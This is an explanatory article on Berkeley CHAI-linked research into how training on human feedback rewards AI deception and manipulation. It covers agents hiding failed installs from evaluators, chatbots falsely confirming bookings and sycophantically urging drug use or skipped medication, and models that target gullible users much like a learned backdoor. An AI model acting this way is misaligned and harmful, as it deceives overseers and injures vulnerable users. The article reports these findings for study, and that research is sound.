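# Research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on manipulation and deception arising from human feedback

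## Learning what people want from their approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method of training AI systems. People judge a system's behaviour, and training makes the system more likely to behave in ways they approve of. But people approve of what looks good to them, which isn't always what is good. In 2024, researchers at or close to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, published two studies of what a system can learn from that difference.

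Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool it calls returns an error. The assistant can report the error or claim that the flight was booked. The user sees only the assistant's message, and rates it. Users tend to give a thumbs down to an honest report of failure and a thumbs up to a false report of success, at least until they discover they have no booking. Training the assistant on such ratings unintentionally favours the false report.

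Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this case with large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The main element of this case already exists in real products. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages the model drew on, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on those ratings.

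### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text, and usually also to imitate good example answers. Paid annotators then read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, typically another neural network, that gives each answer a number. Training adjusts the network until the differences between its numbers predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.

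The last step is reinforcement learning on the assistant. In the loop that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Humans never read most of these responses. The reward model rates them in place of the annotators, so it repeats any mistake it learned from the annotators' judgments.

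When users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, they rate one answer without comparing it to another. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from individually rated answers. Companies have reason to want this data, since it is free, keeps arriving for as long as people use the product, and tracks what customers like.

User feedback comes from the person in the conversation, who may have typed their worries and habits into the chat. Training on this feedback can produce a model that answers differently depending on those details. Unless annotators chat with the model themselves, it generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so Williams and colleagues argue that it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average.

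### What a choice reveals

Whether RLHF can work even in principle depends on how much a person's choices reveal about what the person cares about. To answer that, Lang and colleagues set up the problem in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the flight case it includes the conversation so far, the tool's error message and whether the airline has actually reserved a seat. The system acts, and the state changes, partly by chance. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, written as a probability for each possible action in each state; here the policy is the trained model. The reward R is a number for how good a state is, measured by what the person cares about. The return G of a whole sequence of states is the total reward along the way:

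G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, ... up to a final state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A policy's value is its average return over all the sequences it might produce, and the best policy has the highest value. The person can't write R down, so the hope is to infer it from which sequences they prefer.

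For that one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Boltzmann rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(s preferred to s′) = sigmoid(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two sequences with equal returns are each chosen half the time. As the gap between their returns grows, the one with the higher return is chosen more often, and the positive number β determines how quickly this happens.

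Take three outcomes of the flight request. In A the assistant books a direct flight, in B it books one with a long layover, and in C it reports honestly that it could book nothing. Suppose evaluators who see everything prefer A to B 80% of the time, and set β to 1. Running the rule backwards gives G(A) − G(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If they prefer B to C 60% of the time, then G(B) − G(C) = ln 1.5, about 0.41. Adding the two puts A ahead of C by ln 6, about 1.79, and the rule now predicts that evaluators will pick A over C six times out of seven. (This is a real prediction, and actual people could fail to bear it out.)

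The choices don't determine where the scale starts. Returns of 1.79, 0.41 and 0 produce exactly the same choices as returns of 101.79, 100.41 and 100. This doesn't matter for training, because adding 100 to the return of every sequence adds 100 to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Not knowing β is harmless too, since a different β multiplies all the gaps between returns by the same factor.

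Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the evaluator sees the sequences in full and follows the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence up to one shared constant. The comparisons therefore also determine which policies are best.

But the evaluator's choices don't determine the reward for each step. Without discounting, adding 5 points for reaching the payment page and deducting 5 for leaving it would not change any total. The evaluator would therefore make the same choices under both reward functions, but a policy that does best under one also does best under the other.

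The proof also requires the evaluator to make mistakes of a particular kind. An evaluator who always picks the better sequence reveals only the order A, B, C. Suppose the assistant must choose between booking B for certain and holding out for A, with an even chance of ending up with C. If the returns are 1.79, 0.41 and 0, holding out is worth about 0.90 on average and beats the sure booking. If B were worth 1.50, the order would be the same, but the sure booking would win. The size of the gaps between returns has to be inferred from how often the evaluator picks the worse sequence. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works for Boltzmann noise but fails for many other kinds.

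Real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule, and nobody has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues still assume the rule, but they call this optimistic, meaning they expect the results in practice to be at least as bad as in their model. They drop only the condition that the evaluator sees everything, and from this they derive two failures, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification.

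### Deception, manipulation and sycophancy

People use these three words loosely, and the research depends on keeping them apart.

Lang and colleagues define deception as *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in the pursuit of some outcome other than ...". One of that paper's examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and meant to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany they could attack.

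Under Park and colleagues' definition, an AI system is deceptive if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and something other than accuracy, such as winning or pleasing the user, explains the pattern. The system need not have beliefs or goals. This is looser than ordinary usage; *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. By that stricter standard, one would have to know what goes on inside the booking assistant before calling its false report deceptive, whereas Park and colleagues require only that such reports come regularly and that training on approval explains them. The looser definition doesn't separate a system that plans to mislead from one that has merely picked up a misleading habit, but that seems an acceptable limitation for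 studying what a training signal rewards. Researchers haven't settled on one definition, however. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition on signalling theory, from the study of deception in animals.

Manipulation is harder to pin down. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition and instead described four things that definitions draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the reward that the system gets in training.
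- **Intent:** the system does this as part of something like planning, and not by accident.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off.

Incentives, intent, harm and covertness are each difficult to use in defining manipulation. A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without ever acting on it. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a neural network. Harm depends on contested values, and some covert influence looks benign, such as making organ donation the default on a form. Covertness is the most useful of these criteria for distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly describes manipulation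 as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly.

Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to keep someone from boarding a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. For this reason, they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also expected RLHF in particular to cause problems, since a system trained to get approval likely has an incentive to get it by any means, including manipulation.

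Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users regardless of what is true or good for them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thinks several changes contributed, including the addition of a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

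Park and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of deception. It often is, as when a chatbot confirms a factual error. But a chatbot that encourages someone's anger may not give them any new false belief, and that doesn't make it any less harmful.

### CHAI and the two papers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI around the idea that people shouldn't give a machine a fixed objective, because they can't write down everything they care about. The machine should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. Russell had proposed a technical version of this in 1998, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches an expert act and infers the reward function that would explain the actions. RLHF belongs to the same family of methods, and Lang and colleagues describe the human actions it learns from as statements of preference.

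Faulty feedback is a fundamental problem for a programme that treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Inferring those wants requires an assumption about how they lead to behaviour. A thumbs up on the false booking report could come from a user who wanted a ticket and believed they had one, or from a user who likes cheerful messages and doesn't care about the ticket. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wrong assumption about this link can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward, and that a machine can't learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions, however much of their behaviour it observes.

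*When Your AIs Deceive You*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, is largely CHAI work. Five of its six authors (Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons) were at Berkeley. The lead author, Leon Lang, was at the University of Amsterdam, and CHAI hosted Lang for part of the project. Emmons and Foote had the idea independently. Lang changed its direction and proved most of the results about how much feedback can reveal, while Foote proved the theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification.

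The centre announced the paper as its own research in a news post, CHAI's *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), but the post misstates the central point. It describes the assistant as having a limited view of its surroundings, whereas in the paper the assistant sees everything and the human evaluator doesn't.

The study of user feedback, which appeared in 2025 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, is less closely tied to the centre. It came out of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Micah Carroll of Berkeley, also a lead author of the 2023 paper on manipulation, proposed the idea there to Marcus Williams and Constantin Weisser. Williams wrote most of the code, ran most of the experiments and shares first authorship with Carroll. The other authors were Adhyyan Narang of the University of Washington, Brendan Murphy, an independent researcher, and Dragan, the only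 other person to work on both papers.

MATS funded Williams, Weisser and part of the computing. CHAI and the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, helped with the rest. Williams and colleagues note that some of them belong to CHAI and that it is unrelated to CHAI Research, a chatbot company whose training on user engagement they discuss.

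## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

If the evaluator sees everything, enough comparisons reveal which policies are best. Lang and colleagues dropped only the assumption that the evaluator sees everything. In their model, the AI system still sees the full state at every step, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a log file or a chat message. Different states can produce the same observation, so the evaluator, who still cares about what really happened, has to guess.

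### How good things look

Call the sequence of observations o, and let B(s|o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to the state sequence s after seeing o. The evaluator values what they saw at the average return under this belief:

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s)

Suppose a real flight booking is worth 10 to a user and a false report of one is worth −10. A user who reads that the flight is booked, and is 95% sure that this is true, values the message at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, even if the report is false.

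The evaluator then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with these averages in place of the true returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

Standard RLHF runs the rule backwards as if the evaluator had compared the full state sequences. If O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens, this recovers, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

This is the observation return. J(π) is the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is its average observation return. Standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, the one that looks best to the evaluator.

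The derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same. If chance affected what the evaluator saw, the choice frequencies would be a mix of several sigmoids, and inverting the rule wouldn't give exactly G_obs. The learner must also be free to assign a return to each whole sequence, because G_obs may not be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues argue that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

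### Overestimates and underestimates

For each state sequence, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate the return:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors over the sequences that π produces. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each by comparison with a reference policy π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overestimates more, and the policy looks better.
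- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates less, but the policy is truly worse.

Park and colleagues define deception as behaviour that creates a false belief and serves some outcome other than the truth. The two conditions for deceptive inflation correspond to the two parts of this definition. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

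The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. Let π* be a truly best policy that doesn't look best, and let π_obs be a policy that looks best but isn't truly best. Then, relative to π*, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

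J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side goes up. The right side must also go up, which can happen only if Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the errors are or how often they will occur in training. Overestimation also isn't a reliable sign of a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases where evaluators overestimate the best policy, and others where training selects a worse policy that evaluators underestimate.

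### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can stop after installing the driver, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command suffix that discards error messages.

The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further r, because people dislike hidden failures. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. On seeing that log, the evaluator believes with probability p_hide that the agent hid a failure. With r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5, the possible outcomes are:

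| Outcome | What the log shows | True return | Observation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stops after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, normal logging | Driver installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better to the evaluator than an error message. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the true average return is 3.5 with normal logging and 3 with hidden errors. The evaluator, however, estimates an average of 4.5 for hiding errors, so standard RLHF selects that policy. This average overestimate of 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging, is called deceptive inflation. A false report of a flight booking has the same structure, and Williams and colleagues trained models that produced such reports.

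Hiding a failure looks better than logging it whenever 1 − p_hide(5 + r) is above −4, which means

p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so even an evaluator who thinks a silent log probably hides a failure can reward hiding. With r = 5 the threshold falls to 1/2. Lang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation at various values of r and p_hide, and the policies switched between hiding and not hiding where the formula predicts.

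Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and p_hide is 0.9. Stopping after the driver is then the best choice, with a true return of 1, but the silent log leads the evaluator to estimate its return at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with normal logging has a true return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Standard RLHF therefore shows overjustification, selecting an attempt that will probably fail only because the log will show that the agent isn't hiding anything.

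When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, stopping is the best choice, but standard RLHF never selects it, whatever the value of p_hide. The agent that hides errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

Lang and colleagues' other example has an agent install Python and then, optionally, the package NumPy. Normal logging is silent when NumPy installs successfully, while a verbose option prints a long confirmation the user doesn't want. Installing NumPy is worth 5 points, or 4 with the verbose output, and a failure loses 1 point. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install NumPy with normal logging. But if the evaluator thinks a silent log means more than a 30% chance that NumPy is installed, standard RLHF selects stopping after Python and letting the evaluator believe NumPy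 may be there. Below 30%, it selects verbose logging. It never selects installing NumPy with normal logging, because a silent log gets the same rating with or without NumPy, and trying to install it risks a visible error.

### Objections and replies

The definition of deceptive inflation leaves out intent and depends on how the evaluator actually forms beliefs. In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked whether the definition should assume an ideal reasoner instead. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a fridge door, leading its owner to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. He said the definition leaves out the system's inner workings on purpose, so that it covers deception a system learns by trial and error. Training would select the fridge trick only if it earned approval.

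The choice of reference policy also matters. Filan noted that the truly best policy might keep people very well informed, and then a policy that informs them less could count as deceptive. Emmons said the team had considered allowing any reference policy, but thought a badly chosen one could change the definition's meaning too much. Emmons also believed, correctly, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy. But the proof doesn't require the reference to be optimal. It works for any reference policy that is truly better than the trained one but looks worse.

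Overjustification may not always be bad. Filan liked the idea of a robot that works to keep its owner informed, especially if the owner has to design the next robot. Emmons partly agreed, and described overjustification as a trade-off rather than a new danger. It can be a drawback of people's caution, and it comes from the same incentive that can lead a system to correct people's unfairly low opinion of its work. By definition, though, overjustification lowers the true return. If the user gains more from being informed than they lose, the return should already include that benefit. Filan's point holds when the benefit lies outside the task, as it does for a developer looking for faults.

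The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always hides errors will read every silent log as a failure and correctly value the policy at 3. But evaluators would need to know every policy that training might produce, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Emmons pointed out that even a perfect reasoner may lack the evidence to judge a robot that works in a room without a camera.

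Evaluators rate behaviour during training, so their beliefs also affect the policy that training produces. With even odds of installing CUDA and r = 1, any p_hide below 5/6 leads to a policy that hides, and the correct p_hide would then be 1. Above 5/6, training selects normal logging and silent logs never appear. An evaluator can therefore get better behaviour by being more suspicious than the resulting policy warrants. Emmons said the authors had thought about this as "strategically choosing B".

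One could also call the underlying impossibility trivial, since no rating of appearances can favour the better of two states that look the same. Lang and colleagues give an example with three options. Options A and B normally lead to states that look alike, but B, the best of the three, occasionally leads to option C's state instead. If evaluators prefer the appearance that A and B share, training favours A, which always produces it. If they prefer the appearance of C's state, training favours C. No way of giving feedback makes training favour B. This impossibility only establishes that something can go wrong, whereas Theorem 4.5 also describes what the resulting policy will do to the evaluator's beliefs.

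Filan suspected that the result isn't specific to RLHF. Emmons agreed that any process maximising how good people believe things are should face the same trade-off.

### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF misinterprets the feedback. Emmons gave the example of a person whose screen swaps red and blue. Their feedback favours blue things because those look red to them, and a developer who knows about the screen can work out that they want red. Lang and colleagues asked how far such correction can go if the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

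According to their Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a harmless constant. Γ adds up the rewards of single states into returns, so im Γ contains every return function that comes from such rewards. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the evaluator's average for each observation unchanged. A change in both sets is a possible difference in what the person wants that would never affect their feedback. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity.

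The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely. The true value of each success is 10, but values of 30 with suppression and −10 without it have the same average, so they would lead to the same feedback. Under those values, the policy that hides errors has an average return of 13 and normal logging has −6.5. So a developer who knew B perfectly could still train an agent to hide errors.

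In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, even though the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping after Python. Each of the other logs matches only one course of events, so comparing an error after Python with an error without Python shows what Python alone is worth. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means NumPy was installed, they value that log at 4.5 points more than Python alone. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives the true value of NumPy, 5 points.

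Emmons explained the difference by the proportions in which the evaluator mixes two outcomes. The evaluator's feedback can separate the outcomes if those proportions vary enough between observations, but not if they are always the same.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in simulation, with an artificial evaluator and r = 1:

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Truly best |
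|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log normally |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log normally | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% installed | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% installed | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. The success in the second CUDA case is weak evidence, because the theory predicts that the ambiguity remains there, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck. The two NumPy cases are better evidence, though only for a tiny problem in which the researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

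Real developers would know B only roughly. If the ambiguity is zero, a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred return, with a bound proportional to the error in B. Filan wondered what this means in practice, since the theorem measures the error by the size of a matrix, and it isn't obvious which misunderstandings of people count as small. If the ambiguity isn't zero, correcting for B can backfire, because some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs does.

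Emmons suggested a cheap first experiment in which a language model writes down what a person would probably believe after seeing the log, and the reward model receives this text along with the record of what happened. Developers could also give evaluators better tools for inspecting what an agent did, which takes money and time but doesn't require a theory of what evaluators believe.

### Beliefs about features

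In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace probabilities over complete histories of a computer, which nobody assigns when reading a log, with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. The true return is the sum of the features that are present, each multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum over the features they believe are present. This model also covers an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't understand it.

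In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and sees only valid code. The ratings are then compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Adding a fifth piece, which is also valid but has a vulnerability the evaluator notices, solves the problem. The difference between its rating and the misjudged code's rating shows how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities. This works even if the evaluator never corrects the mistake, as long as the developer knows what the evaluator believed.

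The developer doesn't need to know the person's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that another set of features is sufficient if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the person's features allow, and if no ambiguity remains. They propose looking for such a set in the internal representations of large pretrained models. Their paper is theoretical, so whether those representations are rich enough is an open empirical question.

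### When hiding information helps the user

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI that shared people's goals would ever hide information from them. It uses assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. In one game, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. The best assistant turns logging back on, which reveals errors, whereas standard RLHF can reward hiding them.

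But Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for a perfectly aligned assistant to hide things:

- **It knows something the person doesn't.** If the assistant can't send messages but knows which CUDA versions are compatible with the other software, it should remove the incompatible ones from the list that the person sees.
- **It needs to learn what the person wants.** By changing which options a person sees, the assistant can find out about a preference that their ordinary choices wouldn't reveal.
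- **The person makes mistakes.** A short summary of a command can lead to better choices than the full manual. In one example with a Boltzmann-style chooser, the summary leads to an average payoff of about 3.93 and the manual to about 3.86.

Considered by itself, showing the shortened CUDA list withholds information. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the list which versions are compatible, so they learn more under that policy than they would from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides play optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that is less informative overall. The assistant sometimes does need such a policy when people choose naively or make mistakes.

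They also simulated a person choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. The more private information the assistant had, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding another wasted too much of the person's own private information.

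## Targeted manipulation of users whose feedback rewards harm

In Lang and colleagues' model, evaluators reward bad behaviour because they don't see it. But people also reward bad behaviour they can see. For example, someone who wants to keep gambling may give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encourages them. Williams and colleagues studied both cases by training language models on feedback from simulated users.

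A model engages in feedback gaming when it gets positive feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it. A user is gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them through harmful means. Feedback gaming used to be called feedback tampering, but Williams and colleagues thought that term suggested a deeper and more lasting change in what the user wants. In their experiments, the model exploits the way users already rate replies.

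Some weaknesses are shared by everyone who gives feedback. In a talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) pointed out that all users of a booking assistant can be gamed, because none of them can check on the spot whether the booking went through. Paid annotators have the same weakness. Other weaknesses differ from person to person, and a model can exploit them only if it has information about the person giving the rating. It has such information about users, but usually not about annotators. In products with a memory feature, that information includes notes from earlier conversations.

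### How the training worked

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for the simulated conversations. They covered four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling or hotel reservations:

- **Therapy talk:** A user of a therapy chatbot describes a problem such as drinking, overspending or theft. The chatbot also receives a profile of the user, with their age, job, history and character traits.
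- **Booking:** The assistant calls a booking tool, which always fails. Only the assistant sees the error, and its instructions forbid giving ticket details that didn't come from a successful call.
- **Action advice:** The user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
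- **Political questions:** The user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own, and prefers replies that agree with it.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model held one conversation from each of a batch of new starting prompts. It gave one reply in therapy talk and political questions, and two in the other settings.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, except in action advice, where Williams and colleagues found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini.
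3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The next round then began with the updated model.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The paper's appendix gives a batch size of 160 conversations per environment, while Williams and colleagues' forum post mentions thousands of conversations per round. These figures roughly agree if "environment" in the appendix means each sub-environment. The twelve therapy topics would then produce 1,920 conversations a round, and the 3,200 prompts in each sub-environment would last 20 rounds.

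The results don't seem to depend on KTO. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the models learned

The model in training was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases in action advice. In the first experiments all users were gameable, and their average ratings rose in every setting:

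| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | 8 | 25,600 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Harm rose along with the ratings within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge how harmful the conversations were, except in action advice, where they counted how often the simulated user took the risky action. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. It confirmed a restaurant booking that it had failed to make, and it praised Stalin when asked about force in politics. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

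Gameable feedback alone didn't guarantee this outcome. The training loop finds better-rated replies only through random variation, and here the model's safety training often discouraged the best-rated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at learning small changes to harmless replies that slightly raise the rating.

The researchers repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in these models too. They tuned the training less carefully for Gemma-2, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

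Some of the behaviour carried over to settings the model hadn't trained on. After training on action advice alone, Llama consistently made false claims about bookings, and its rating in the booking setting rose from 2.91 to 7.68. But training on political questions lowered the booking rating slightly, to 2.46.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Treating all users as gameable is less reasonable in therapy conversations than in booking, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than get encouragement for something they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated two kinds of therapy user. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and that the others wanted it to tell them not to. The user profiles also portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent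 on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to harm them while behaving well with everyone else. Ratings rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. The model trained only on gameable users averaged just 1.42 from non-gameable ones, presumably because it encouraged them as well.

Training favours targeting because, on these numbers, it produces a higher average rating. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone would average about 1.6, far below the original model's 6.7. The targeting model reaches 7.1. Only about 0.04 points of its gain come from gameable users, so a developer watching the average rating would have almost no sign of how the model was treating them.

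To illustrate the targeting, Williams and colleagues wrote two versions of a user called Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff, snaps at his wife and wants to stop. His message and history are the same in both. In one version he is willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the model praises his courage and offers to help. In the other he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, and the model tells him that his staff and family are to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

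The word "gullible" might seem to give the game away, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour:** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profile implied gullibility.
- **First message:** There was no profile, only a difference in how users wrote. The model learned quickly when the difference was fairly clear. When it was subtle, the model struggled to tell users apart from one message but did better after a second.
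- **No difference at the start:** Both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It learned to do this, but often guessed wrong.

In the two hardest versions, with subtle or no differences at the start, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% with other users. Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible slows learning because it makes a safety-trained model more careful. These experiments show that the cue can be arbitrary, but not that a model could learn an arbitrary cue from 2% of users.

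In the forum post, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris, for example, even though far less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If they are right, a company with millions of users could have enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

### Personalisation and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular cue. Researchers usually study backdoors that someone planted on purpose. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation can create one without an attacker, since a model that adapts to each user's feedback may learn harmful behaviour that appears only with a certain kind of user profile. Users could also train such behaviour into a model, deliberately or unknowingly.

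In one check, a short description of the user was enough to trigger the behaviour. The researchers asked a model trained on therapy talk, with 10% of users gameable, whether someone who had never tried methamphetamine should use it. The model strongly advised against it. When they added two lines saying that the user depended heavily on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

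### Safety data and veto models

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into every round of training, hoping to keep the model from trying out the worst replies. The data came from two public collections of judgements about harmful and harmless replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the data didn't help much even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

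Their other safeguard was a veto model. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. This looked promising, because an outsider can easily see that a chatbot shouldn't encourage heroin use, however much the user liked the reply. They tried four versions:

- **Normal:** The veto model received a general instruction to identify harmful replies.
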